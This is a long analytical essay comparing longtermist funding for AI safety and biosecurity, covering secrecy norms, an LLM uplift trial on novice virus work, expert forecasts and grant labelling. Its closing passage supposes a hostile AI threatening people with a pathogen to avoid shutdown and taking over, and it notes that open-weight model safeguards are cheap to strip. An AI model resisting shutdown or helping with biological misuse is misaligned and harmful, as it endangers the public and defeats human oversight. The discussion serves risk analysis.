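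AI safety has fewer of these obstacles. When Cotra published her forecast of transformative AI, readers could check her assumptions, find her error about algorithms and recalculate the date. A newcomer can take a public course, test a current AI system or measure its abilities on a published benchmark, and the results may impress an employer who has never met them. AI companies keep many secrets, but outsiders don't need them to understand why a system that behaves well in tests might behave differently later.

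Biosecurity's secrecy is only partly about dangerous information. A grantmaker who joined the 2023 discussion said that writing for the public took time and that their organisation also worried about its reputation and donor relationships. The grantmaker thought these obstacles were easier to remove than information hazards. If so, the field could become more open without changing its rules about dangerous scenarios.

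### Thorstad's objection and the defence of secrecy

The philosopher David Thorstad has complained about secret evidence. While preparing his critique of biological risk estimates, he asked prominent effective altruists, including some in biosecurity, what danger they had in mind. They said the details were too hazardous to share. He suggested that they take their evidence to a government health agency or the CIA for an independent assessment, but they declined. One said they understood why he could not believe them and could live with that.

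He objects that evidence nobody will disclose cannot support a high estimate of risk. Suppose, for example, that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that specialists have found a genuine existential threat. If they have, there is a 90% chance that they will say so. If they haven't, there is still a 45% chance that they will claim they have, because they may be mistaken or deferring to one another. Hearing the claim should then raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to only 18%.

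An independent review would give outsiders much better evidence about the claim. If reviewers would confirm 90% of genuine threats but only 5% of false ones, their confirmation should raise the outsider's estimate that the threat is genuine from 10% to 67%. The reviewers could keep the details secret, so Thorstad's proposal would have addressed his own objection without publication, provided the specialists trusted the reviewers not to leak or misuse the information.

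Mirror bacteria are some evidence in the specialists' favour, since a danger they had discussed privately convinced many outside scientists. But people are more likely to publish their strongest cases, and the scientists chose this one partly because publishing it seemed safe. Other secret threats may be more or less convincing. The objection is also little guide to how large the risk is. A specialist with good evidence can reasonably hold a high estimate, even if an outsider who hasn't seen it should not.

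The main defence of secrecy is that a group that stays silent can usually undo the harm by publishing later, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous idea once it has spread. Gregory Lewis and colleagues, including Snyder-Beattie, argued in 2019 that researchers should consider how much new information would help people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it, and disclose it in ways that favour those trying to prevent harm. Even a general remark can be harmful if it draws attention to an idea that malicious people had overlooked. One participant in the 2023 discussion had heard that several governments started biological weapons programmes because they believed other governments considered such weapons powerful.

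Scientists also have strong personal reasons to publish. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that controversial findings can get a researcher into the most prestigious journals, and that he had seen no incentive as strong to withhold them. On this view, the norms correct a tendency to reveal too much, so a community that followed them would look secretive compared with the rest of science.

One of Franz and Alexanian's experts thought the norms had gone too far. This expert said that an enormous amount of information is already public and argued that defenders who refuse to study threats weaken their own defenses. The experts also disagreed about how hard it is to turn information into a weapon. Keeping an idea quiet is much more valuable if a small group could complete the practical steps quickly than if those steps take years and leave signs that investigators can detect.

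Opinion on mirror life has moved towards openness. A RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and scientific skills are spread around the world, and countries that hide their work invite suspicion. But the wider norms remain. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* describes a separate project studying which research could lead to mirror life. Its team still plans to coordinate with other organisations to limit information hazards.

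### Defences that need no secrets

Biosecurity can avoid some of the harms of secrecy by working on defences that don't depend on which pathogen appears. Snyder-Beattie's *The Four Pillars* (2025) sets out such a plan, using mirror bacteria as its example of an extreme threat. Three of the pillars are protective equipment, early detection and "biohardening" (making buildings safer from airborne pathogens). These would give people time to develop the fourth, medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the plan could cut the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half.

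Snyder-Beattie demonstrated some of the equipment to 80,000 Hours. He recommends elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber-like masks that keep out about 99% of particles and last around 20 years in storage. He also suggests cleaning indoor air with propylene glycol, which damages the outer membranes of pathogens and is already used in theatrical fog. Engineers can improve either one without learning how to make a dangerous organism, and they can publish their results.

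Cheap defences also take less evidence to justify. The researcher who started the 2023 discussion considered powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood. Supplying 1% of the world's population at $500 each would cost $40 billion, and the respirators would last about five years. A government would need strong evidence of an extreme threat before spending so much, and specialists might refuse to provide that evidence.

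Snyder-Beattie's preferred equipment is far cheaper. He guessed that a philanthropist could protect all of Norway for about $50 million, or roughly $9 a person. At that price, masks for the same 1% of the world would cost about $720 million, or $36 million a year if they lasted 20 years, compared with $8 billion a year for the powered respirators. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian figure was a passing remark and powered respirators can offer better protection. Even so, a donor who doubted the secret evidence might buy the cheaper masks as insurance against another natural pandemic.

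Much of the case for preparing governments can also rest on ordinary dangers. One participant argued in 2023 that natural pandemics and laboratory accidents alone justified most of the policies longtermists wanted. That argument is less persuasive to longtermists deciding between AI and biosecurity, because they care most about rare catastrophes that could end humanity. COVID-19 gave them abundant public evidence about pandemics, but little about the kind they feared most.

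### Can secrecy explain the gap?

Secrecy cannot by itself have caused AI's lead, because norms about secrecy were much the same before and after 2020. Esvelt (2018) wrote about information hazards and pandemics more than a year before COVID-19 appeared, and Open Philanthropy was already studying mirror life by 2019, when the movement spent equally on AI and biosecurity. Members also rated biosecurity higher in 2022 than in 2020, though they had not learned what the specialists knew.

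Biosecurity's secrecy norms could have held the field back more as AI safety grew, even though nobody had tightened them. When both fields were small, each could recruit through personal contacts. After ChatGPT, AI safety could attract people who had never met anyone in the field, while biosecurity still had to persuade many potential recruits privately.

If private information explained the difference in priorities, people with access to it should have favoured biosecurity more than people without it. The FTX Future Fund's grants fit this prediction, because its staff favoured biosecurity while its outside regrantors favoured AI. But differences in grant size may explain this instead, and it is not known how many people in either group had heard about secret threats.

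The views of the movement's leaders are stronger evidence against the secrecy explanation. The leaders already preferred AI by a wide margin before the pandemic, even though they had better access to specialists than ordinary members did. Open Philanthropy's managers could question their own biosecurity staff, so secrecy probably didn't keep them from understanding the danger. It could have limited their biosecurity grants only indirectly, by leaving too few people and projects to fund.

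Biosecurity then grew even though the norms of secrecy remained. Coefficient Giving's funding for the field rose about fivefold between 2024 and 2026. The increase began soon after the warning about mirror bacteria, but Coefficient Giving had known about the danger for years and does not list its disclosure among the main reasons for expanding. *The Four Pillars* cannot account for much of the growth in 2025 either, because Snyder-Beattie published it that October. Specialists had been recommending protective equipment and ultraviolet light since at least 2023, so a shortage of topics that were safe to discuss cannot explain why the increase did not come until 2025.

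Secrecy probably limited biosecurity's workforce more than its funding. A few well-informed grantmakers can approve large grants without telling the public why, but recruiting hundreds of workers requires convincing people who can't see the private evidence. That would help explain why the advisers who encouraged people to leave AI for biosecurity in 2025 worried more about finding capable recruits than about finding donors.

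## How much biological risk now runs through AI

Biosecurity funding may also have stayed level because AI work began to do part of what biosecurity work had done. If the most likely source of an engineered pandemic is someone using a chatbot, then training chatbots to refuse to help is a form of biosecurity, even if the funder calls it AI safety. Donors who believed this could have chosen AI without caring any less about pandemics. This explanation requires that most biological risk depends on AI and that the AI work donors support reduces that risk.

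### Risks with and without AI

AI could add to biological risk in three ways. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, could explain techniques and correct mistakes for people trying to misuse biology. Specialised design tools, which produce genetic sequences instead of text, could help people design agents unlike any in nature. And an AI system that had escaped human control could itself use biology to attack people.

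At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the evidence on chatbots and design tools and called the existing studies "nascent, often speculative" or limited in their methods. Design tools have since become more impressive. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August 2026 that AI had helped compose complete, working genomes, 16 of which became viruses that killed bacteria. The viruses cannot infect humans, but the host of RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) called a result of this kind a warning sign. Design tools can be much smaller than a chatbot, so precautions at the large AI companies may not cover them. No comparable experiment yet supports the scenario in which an AI system itself uses biology to attack people.

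Several biological risks would exist without AI. Natural pandemics are the most familiar, but Ord estimates that they contribute little to existential risk. Laboratory accidents are "not uncommon", according to a *BMJ* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Governments can run weapons programmes with their own scientists, who need instruction from AI less than novices do. Well-meaning researchers could also create mirror bacteria.

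AI safety work addresses some risks on this list better than others. Research on keeping AI systems under control might prevent one from using a pathogen as a weapon, but it would not stop a person from misusing a chatbot that follows instructions. Preventing such misuse requires refusals, monitoring and limits on who can use the most capable models. Design tools need their own restrictions, and none of these measures does much about laboratory accidents or natural outbreaks. So even if most biological risk involved AI, a donor funding research on AI control would help reduce only part of it.

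### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on chatbots comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives a person over other available tools. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

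The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were given a laboratory and materials but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

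The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached almost every intermediate step.

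After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times, with an upper bound of 2.35. Even at that upper bound, novices' success rate would rise from 6.6% to only about 16%.

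#### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One reading of the trial is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and cannot easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work. If a lack of tacit knowledge was the obstacle, better chatbots might not help much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published by SecureBio and RAND in November, partly contradicts this reading. It examines the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, focusing on a planning decision in one core task. The decision needed no manual skill, and in the original results 56 of the participants with AI appeared to have made it correctly. But many of them had hedged by requesting several materials, only some of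 which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

| Participants with AI, one core task | Original count | From the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

In the original count, almost everyone knew what to do and most failed in the lab. Judging from the notebooks, about half seem to have chosen an unworkable plan before starting the lab work, often after incorrect advice from a model. Lab skill still mattered, since only 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan (41%) finished. The others may have finished at a lower rate even with a workable plan, because those who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with.

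Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They therefore think future trials could find more uplift. That is a reasonable inference, but a novice who gets correct advice may still fail to complete the work.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by other scientists at SecureBio, goes further. It argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, stresses that making a dangerous virus is harder than the theory suggests. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says information is one small step on a long pathway with technical, operational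 and motivational barriers. The trial did not test some of these barriers, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

The trial also tested only novices. AI might help trained scientists more, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, but they also need less help. We therefore can't infer much from the trial about how useful AI would be to a government or a skilled group.

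It will be hard to run new trials fast enough to keep up with the models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says the Active Site trial needed the full attention of four people for over a year. It considers a shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than their cost. Funders will probably have to keep basing decisions on results from models that developers have already replaced.

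### What experts expected

Before the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how much AI would increase that likelihood. The two groups gave similar answers. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers. The last column compares each answer with the baseline.

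| Scenario | Risk in one year | Share of the risk above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | none |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 80% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 76% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 25% |

These answers come close to supporting the claim that most biological risk depends on AI. The experts mostly expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test. If the experts were right about what that result would mean, four fifths of the yearly risk already depended on AI in 2025.

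A later survey makes that conclusion doubtful. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question after o3 had matched virologists on the test. The median was still 0.3%, not 1.5%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different respondents, but the answers suggest that forecasters give such a test result less weight once it has happened.

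The same 77 people also predicted the results of the Active Site trial. Their median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 7% without AI and 5% with it. The virologists were the furthest off, expecting 40% of the AI group to succeed. The forecasters had therefore expected AI to take longer to pass written tests than it did, and had overestimated how much that ability would help a novice in a laboratory.

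Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median estimate for that scenario was 0.7%. By that estimate, AI would account for somewhat more than half of the risk, since 0.4 of the 0.7 percentage points are above the original baseline of 0.3%.

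Nobody had observed an uplift of that size. Most biological risk would run through AI if language models gave novices large practical help, but in mid-2025 they apparently did not. The forecasters expected only modest progress. They predicted that the AI group's success rate would be 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Their record on written tests is a reason not to rely on these predictions.

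The forecasts also have limited relevance to existential risk. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be terrible but much smaller than COVID-19. AI might account for most of the smaller attacks by individuals, while the worst catastrophes could still depend on governments or mirror bacteria. AI could also contribute more to the worst catastrophes than to smaller attacks, if people eventually use design tools to make biological agents that nobody could otherwise have produced.

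#### The developers' precautions

AI companies had to decide how to treat their models before the trial's results were available. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Tests of biological knowledge influenced these decisions, according to the newspaper. On SecureBio's virology test, leading experts averaged 22% and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

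A company's failure to rule out a danger does not show that the danger exists. The standard is deliberately cautious, because proof might come only with an attack. The trial's result is therefore compatible with the companies' decisions. The trial also used models without the filters that ordinary users face.

In another study, novices who took the virology test with the help of AI scored 28%, far below the models' own scores. The novices may have used different models from those tested alone, but the gap suggests that they get only part of the knowledge available from a model. If people become better at using AI, or models come to require less skill to question, uplift could grow without any increase in that knowledge.

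### AI safeguards or masks

Even if AI carries most of the biological risk, it isn't obvious that donors should fund safeguards against AI misuse rather than protective equipment and clean air, which work whether a pathogen comes from a chatbot user, a laboratory accident or nature.

In their scenario where the ability to make influenza is widespread, the experts forecast that AI would add 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk and that safeguards would remove 0.85 of those points, or 89%. But the safeguards required developers to keep their most capable models closed, so that outsiders could use them only through the developer's service. They also required strong protection against users who try to trick models into answering, and compulsory screening of DNA orders, which is a biosecurity measure.

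The requirement that models be closed is the hardest to meet, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. RAND tested several and found them comparable in ability to the leading closed models, with safeguards that were easy and cheap to remove. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* concludes that restrictions on access will probably fail and that defences against the pathogens themselves are the most likely to work. A donor who accepted all its claims about AI's dangers could still decide to give nothing to AI safety.

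Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its defence plan could at least halve the risk of the worst biological catastrophes. By a rough calculation, if AI accounts for 80% of that risk, safeguards on AI would have to prevent at least 63% of the AI-related part to halve the total. If AI accounts for 57%, they would have to prevent at least 88%. If AI accounts for less than half, even perfect safeguards would reduce the total by less than the team thinks its plan could.

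The calculation ignores cost, which could reverse the result, and it applies shares from forecasts of ordinary epidemics to much worse events. Even so, it explains why people who agree about AI can disagree about where to give. They may differ on whether open-weight models will keep up with closed ones, or on how many people would wear a good mask in time.

In August 2026, RAND (2026) recommended both approaches, among others, in a strategy of nine measures based on the principle that no single safeguard is enough. Five measures restrict dangerous information and AI tools or detect their misuse, one expands the screening of biological materials, and three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and responding quickly. A lone individual might give up if they could not get information or materials. But a government programme can work around such barriers, so RAND puts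 more hope in raising its costs and its chance of getting caught.

#### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

Coefficient Giving also funds both. In spring 2026 its biosecurity team invited applications of at most 500 words from anyone with a suitable project. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), the team expected to give more than $100 million that year. It sought technical safeguards that would keep "terrorists, states, or AI agents" from acquiring powerful biological weapons.

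The team wanted to fund four kinds of work:

- physical defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, air filters and disinfectant vapours
- technical safeguards, including DNA screening and software that detects misuse of AI
- policy and advocacy
- recruitment and training.

On AI-enabled biology, the team prioritised tests convincing enough to make people act if a model fails them, and safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. One suggested project would test whether AI can help experts, who were not included in the Active Site trial. Coefficient Giving also suggested studying how quickly open-weight models are catching up, which should inform the choice between safeguards and physical defences.

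Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget pays for these AI projects, so AI has given the biosecurity team more to do. If AI work had absorbed biosecurity, one would expect the organization's AI teams to have taken over the projects and the biosecurity team to have shrunk.

### How funders label overlapping grants

Grants for work on AI and biology can count towards either cause. If Coefficient Giving records many of them as AI grants, its totals overstate the gap between AI and biosecurity funding.

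A sample of 25 grants from the biosecurity list in Coefficient Giving's database, worth $34.4 million in total, includes a few ambiguous cases. A $2.3 million grant to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks has AI as its stated focus area. Coefficient Giving's database labels a $5.1 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in August 2024 as biosecurity, while Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, includes it on its own biosecurity list but labels it AI. These two grants make up more than a fifth of the money in the sample.

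Some related grants are labelled only as AI. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a $37,000 grant to measure how a group of experts performs on SecureBio's virology test. The grant's focus area is AI, although the recipient is a biosecurity organisation.

Some biosecurity funding is also counted under a third label, scientific research. In April 2024 the Belgian university KU Leuven received $3.55 million for research on influenza drugs. Good Ventures includes the grant on the biosecurity list, but both Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy label it scientific research. Open Philanthropy had a separate category for science that supports biosecurity, which it used for work on drugs against henipaviruses, a group of dangerous animal viruses.

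It is unclear how Coefficient Giving treated these grants in its published totals. The table shows how much different treatments would change the 2024 figures.

| Treatment of 2024 grants | AI | Biosecurity | AI ÷ biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals as published | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| Move the Resilience grant from AI to biosecurity | $163 million | $35 million | 4.6 |
| Move it from biosecurity to AI | $173 million | $25 million | 7.0 |
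| Add the Leuven grant to biosecurity | $168 million | $34 million | 5.0 |

The label on a single grant can therefore change the 2024 ratio by a point or more. But labelling is unlikely to have created the gap. AI and biosecurity would be equal only if Coefficient Giving had recorded $69 million of biosecurity grants as AI, about 41% of its AI total that year. The ratio would be three to one, as the movement's leaders wanted in 2020, if it had recorded about $20 million that way. That is more plausible, but it is still more than twice the combined value of the two ambiguous AI grants in the sample, which may not both date from 2024.

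Some grant labels make the gap look smaller than it is. When the biosecurity team funds tests of language models, the money presumably counts as biosecurity, though many AI safety groups do similar work. Unrestricted gifts are even harder to classify. RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026), for example, discloses that unrestricted gifts recommended by Coefficient Giving helped fund RAND's research on AI-enabled biological threats.

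### Did AI absorb biosecurity?

The gap between AI and biosecurity had opened by 2024, when there was little evidence that AI helped people misuse biology. Funders could have anticipated that danger, but if it had driven their AI grants, those grants should have concentrated on misuse. Instead, the large grants that Coefficient Giving has since described went mostly to organisations that work on making AI do what people intend or on tracking its progress.

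The evidence that AI adds to biological risk became stronger in 2025, as models matched virologists on written tests and companies tightened their precautions. Biosecurity's share of Coefficient Giving's money rose slightly that year. It should have fallen further if AI work had been replacing biosecurity.

Concern about AI may even have helped biosecurity funding grow. In *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*, an EA Forum post announcing the 2026 call, cwbakerlee (2026) warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop and that AI systems might themselves use biotechnology harmfully, and also mentioned mirror bacteria. The team considered these problems increasingly urgent and wanted to "spend more and spend faster as a result". This is direct testimony that AI led a biosecurity funder to expand, but it dates from April 2026 and may not explain the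 increase a year earlier.

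## Whether transformative AI limits the value of biosecurity work

Longtermists might also have favoured AI because they expected it to limit how long all other work could do good. If transformative AI arrives in ten years and then either ends the danger of pandemics or destroys humanity, a biosecurity programme can only do good during those ten years. A donor who believed this could keep biosecurity funding level even as the danger from engineered pandemics grew.

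The reasoning is much older than the funding gap. Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, could help "reduce or eliminate other existential risks". The order in which technologies arrive would therefore matter. If superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, for example, people might avoid the dangers of nanotechnology altogether, whereas they would have to survive the dangers of both if nanotechnology came first. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to minimise the overall risk.

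This idea was therefore available to longtermists in 2019, when they spent equal amounts on AI and biosecurity. The main change after that was in the expected date of transformative AI, which became much earlier from 2022 onwards.

### Undercutting and outweighing

AI outweighs biosecurity if a dollar does more good when spent on AI, even though a dollar spent on biosecurity does as much good as before. It undercuts biosecurity if the arrival of transformative AI makes biosecurity spending less useful. A donor who thinks AI only outweighs biosecurity might still fund an unusually good or neglected biosecurity project, but if AI undercuts biosecurity almost completely, even the best project is worth little.

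Transformative AI could limit the value of biosecurity work in three scenarios. In the optimistic one, a superintelligent AI that does what people want prevents pandemics better than any human programme could. In the pessimistic one, AI kills everyone, including the people whom better masks would have saved from a pandemic. In the third, AI changes technology and politics so much that today's plans no longer make sense, and donors should save their money until conditions are more stable.

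All three rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Nearly all the value of the future depends on how the AI transition goes, and work on other problems has no significant effect of its own.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to help the transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, does that.
4. Therefore only direct work on AI is effective.

The first premise holds only if AI transforms the world quickly and almost completely. If AI changes one industry and one country after another over several decades, people will need pandemic defences throughout that period. Forecasts of total transformation have failed before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. His mistake is weak evidence about AI, because nuclear weapons are only one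 precedent.

The pessimistic argument also requires near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. If the chance is 10%, pandemic defences keep 90% of their value, and at 30%, the top of Cotra's 20–30% range, they still keep 70%. According to a comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, someone who is at least 99% sure that AI will cause extinction could reasonably try to stop it or give to charities that help people now, but would have little reason to support other longtermist projects.

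The advice to wait applies to AI work too. If nobody can tell which plans will make sense after the transition, safety research on today's models may also become irrelevant. Biosecurity would also lose many of its experts during the wait, because they would have to find other jobs. Some biosecurity knowledge should remain useful after the transition, since a good filter will trap particles whatever happens to politics.

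The third premise is the least convincing for biosecurity. An engineered pandemic during the AI transition could make the transition go badly, so pandemic defences contribute to a good transition even if the people who build them never work with AI.

Hayley Clatterbuck, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, has argued against writing off other causes in this way. One critic told her that she was attacking an extreme claim and ignoring the obvious reason to prioritise AI, which is that it matters more. The critic found it very plausible that AI work almost always outweighs the alternatives, whether or not it undercuts their value. Clatterbuck agreed that undercutting would not matter if other projects were never undercut but always outweighed, but she doubted that this was generally true.

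Another critic suggested that AI might reduce the value of other work by 50–90%. Clatterbuck agreed that the prospect of AI solving a problem can take "chunks" out of a project's value, but she rejected a standard discount because AI can also make a problem worse. For example, she thought that restricting the ingredients of biological weapons is currently a good bet but not a great one, because the main obstacle to making the weapons is lack of knowledge. If AI supplied that knowledge, the restrictions would look much more valuable.

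#### The claim that nothing is neutral towards AI

Some longtermists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They expect superintelligence to be either extremely good or extremely bad for whatever people value, so almost any plan for the long-run future has to take it into account. A helpful superintelligence would make wealth, knowledge and happiness grow faster, and a small early increase in growth makes an enormous difference over time. They think no other cause has such large upsides and downsides, so longtermists should not divide their effort among several. On this view, even most longtermists with a background in biology should work on AI or on something that improves its development.

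The argument also depends on biological risk being small, and its defenders think it is. They suggest that humanity could recover from a population of about 1,000. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 survivors.

Opponents replied that a collapse could be permanent even if many people survived it. If a tenth of collapses were permanent, a 10% chance of collapse would mean a 1% existential risk, the bottom of Snyder-Beattie's range for biological risk. Opponents also pointed out that humanity has to survive until AI arrives to benefit from it. The dispute is mostly about whether AI outweighs biosecurity, since a tiny biological risk would make biosecurity a poor investment even if transformative AI never arrived.

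### What a deadline does to the benefit

A simple model shows how much an early AI transition could reduce the value of a biosecurity programme. Ord's 1 in 30 estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.033% a year. A programme that takes five years to build and then removes a tenth of that risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.32 percentage points over the remaining 95 years.

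If transformative AI arrives in year 10 and either ends biological risk or ends humanity, the programme has only five useful years, and its benefit falls 19-fold, to about 0.017 points. But AI might make the years before the transition more dangerous by helping people develop biological weapons. If the yearly risk in that period is five times as high, the programme prevents five times as much, and its benefit falls only about fourfold. The table shows other variations.

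| Assumptions | Benefit in percentage points | Cut in the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI within the century | 0.32 | none |
| AI ends the risk in year 10 | 0.017 | 19-fold |
| AI ends the risk in year 10, and the yearly risk is five times as high until then | 0.083 | 3.8-fold |
| AI ends the risk in year 20 | 0.050 | 6.3-fold |
| AI ends the risk in year 10, but the programme is ready in two and a half years | 0.025 | 13-fold |
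| AI halves the risk in year 10 instead of ending it | 0.17 | 1.9-fold |

Speed is much more valuable if transformative AI arrives early. Finishing the programme in two and a half years instead of five would raise its benefit by 50% if transformative AI arrived in year 10, but by less than 3% if it never arrived. A programme that took 11 years to build would achieve nothing before an arrival in year 10.

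The fivefold increase in risk is an assumption, but Snyder-Beattie's estimate makes it less arbitrary. He told 80,000 Hours that he puts the risk in our lifetimes at 1–3%, and according to Ajeya Cotra, that figure already accounts for his short AI timelines. If a 2% risk all fell within the next ten years, it would average 0.2% a year, six times the rate in the model. The multiple would be lower if he expects some of the risk to come after superintelligence.

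The 19-fold figure depends heavily on assuming that the programme would otherwise have worked for 95 years. Few programmes would last that long without further spending. Snyder-Beattie's preferred respirators last about 20 years in storage. A programme that worked from year 5 to year 25 would lose only three quarters of its benefit if AI ended the risk in year 10. If the risk also rose fivefold before the transition, the programme would do 25% more good than it would have without AI.

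The model also assumes that the danger builds steadily. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk, such as an asteroid strike, as one that grows with the time people are exposed to it. A step risk comes from a change, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and generally does not depend on how long the change takes. The model treats engineered pandemics as a state risk, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classes them as a step risk that comes with new biotechnology.

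As in Bostrom's nanotechnology example, the order in which the technologies arrive matters. If AI speeds up biology so much that the whole 1 in 30 risk falls between years 5 and 10, the programme reduces the risk by about 0.33 percentage points, as much as it would have over a century without AI. If the dangerous biotechnology would arrive only after a helpful superintelligence, the programme prevents nothing. A forecast of AI's date alone is not enough to determine the order.

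### Objections to treating AI as a deadline

A biological catastrophe before the transition to transformative AI would also destroy the future that the transition was expected to bring. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) examines the case for reducing existential risk if humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will give way to very low risk if humanity survives it. The prospect of a helpful superintelligence is one of the main reasons to expect risk to fall that far.

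Suppose that without AI humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, so its expected future is about five centuries. Suppose also that a helpful AI would cut the risk to 0.1% a century, extending the expected future to about 1,000 centuries, but that there is a 10% chance AI kills everyone instead. The expected future with AI is then about 900 centuries, so preventing extinction in year 7 is worth roughly 180 times as much as it would be without AI, which far outweighs the 19-fold cut.

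On these assumptions, the optimistic story makes biosecurity and preventing an AI catastrophe more valuable by the same factor. A donor choosing between the two fields would still count the shorter period against biosecurity, but the biosecurity project would remain well worth funding if there were money for both.

The gain also depends on the period of danger ending. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists overvalue preventing one catastrophe when they ignore the chance of another. According to *Summary*, an outline of his paper, this criticism applies to a widely cited cost-effectiveness estimate for biosecurity by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. People saved from a pandemic would still have to survive AI, which reduces the benefit by 10–30% at the probabilities used here. If the risk stayed at 20% per century after the transition,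 the 180-fold gain would disappear.

#### Whether AI would make biology safe

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that an aligned superintelligence would end other risks because, by definition, it would be safe itself and powerful enough to remove other dangers. AI could be transformative without being that powerful. Software that made the economy grow ten times as fast might design a vaccine in a day but still be unable to build factories or persuade people to accept it. If it obeyed human law, political resistance could also stop it from monitoring every laboratory.

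Faster science might help attackers as much as defenders. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the United States had paid well over $1 billion for enough smallpox vaccine to cover its population, while a researcher had synthesised the related horsepox virus for about $100,000. AI could lower both costs without changing the ratio between them, which is at least 10,000 to 1. Snyder-Beattie was more optimistic about physical defences, because a microbe cannot get through a wall or a good filter, however well it is designed. But somebody would still have to buy and install those defences, no matter how intelligent AI became.

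Pandemic defences could also weaken a hostile AI. Disease would not harm it, so it might use a pathogen against people, or threaten to if they tried to shut it down. Snyder-Beattie argued that good defences would make pathogens less attractive as a weapon, which he called "deterrence by denial". The defences would then be most useful during the transition to transformative AI. Cotra thought this strengthened the case for biosecurity only moderately, because an AI would have other ways to take over.

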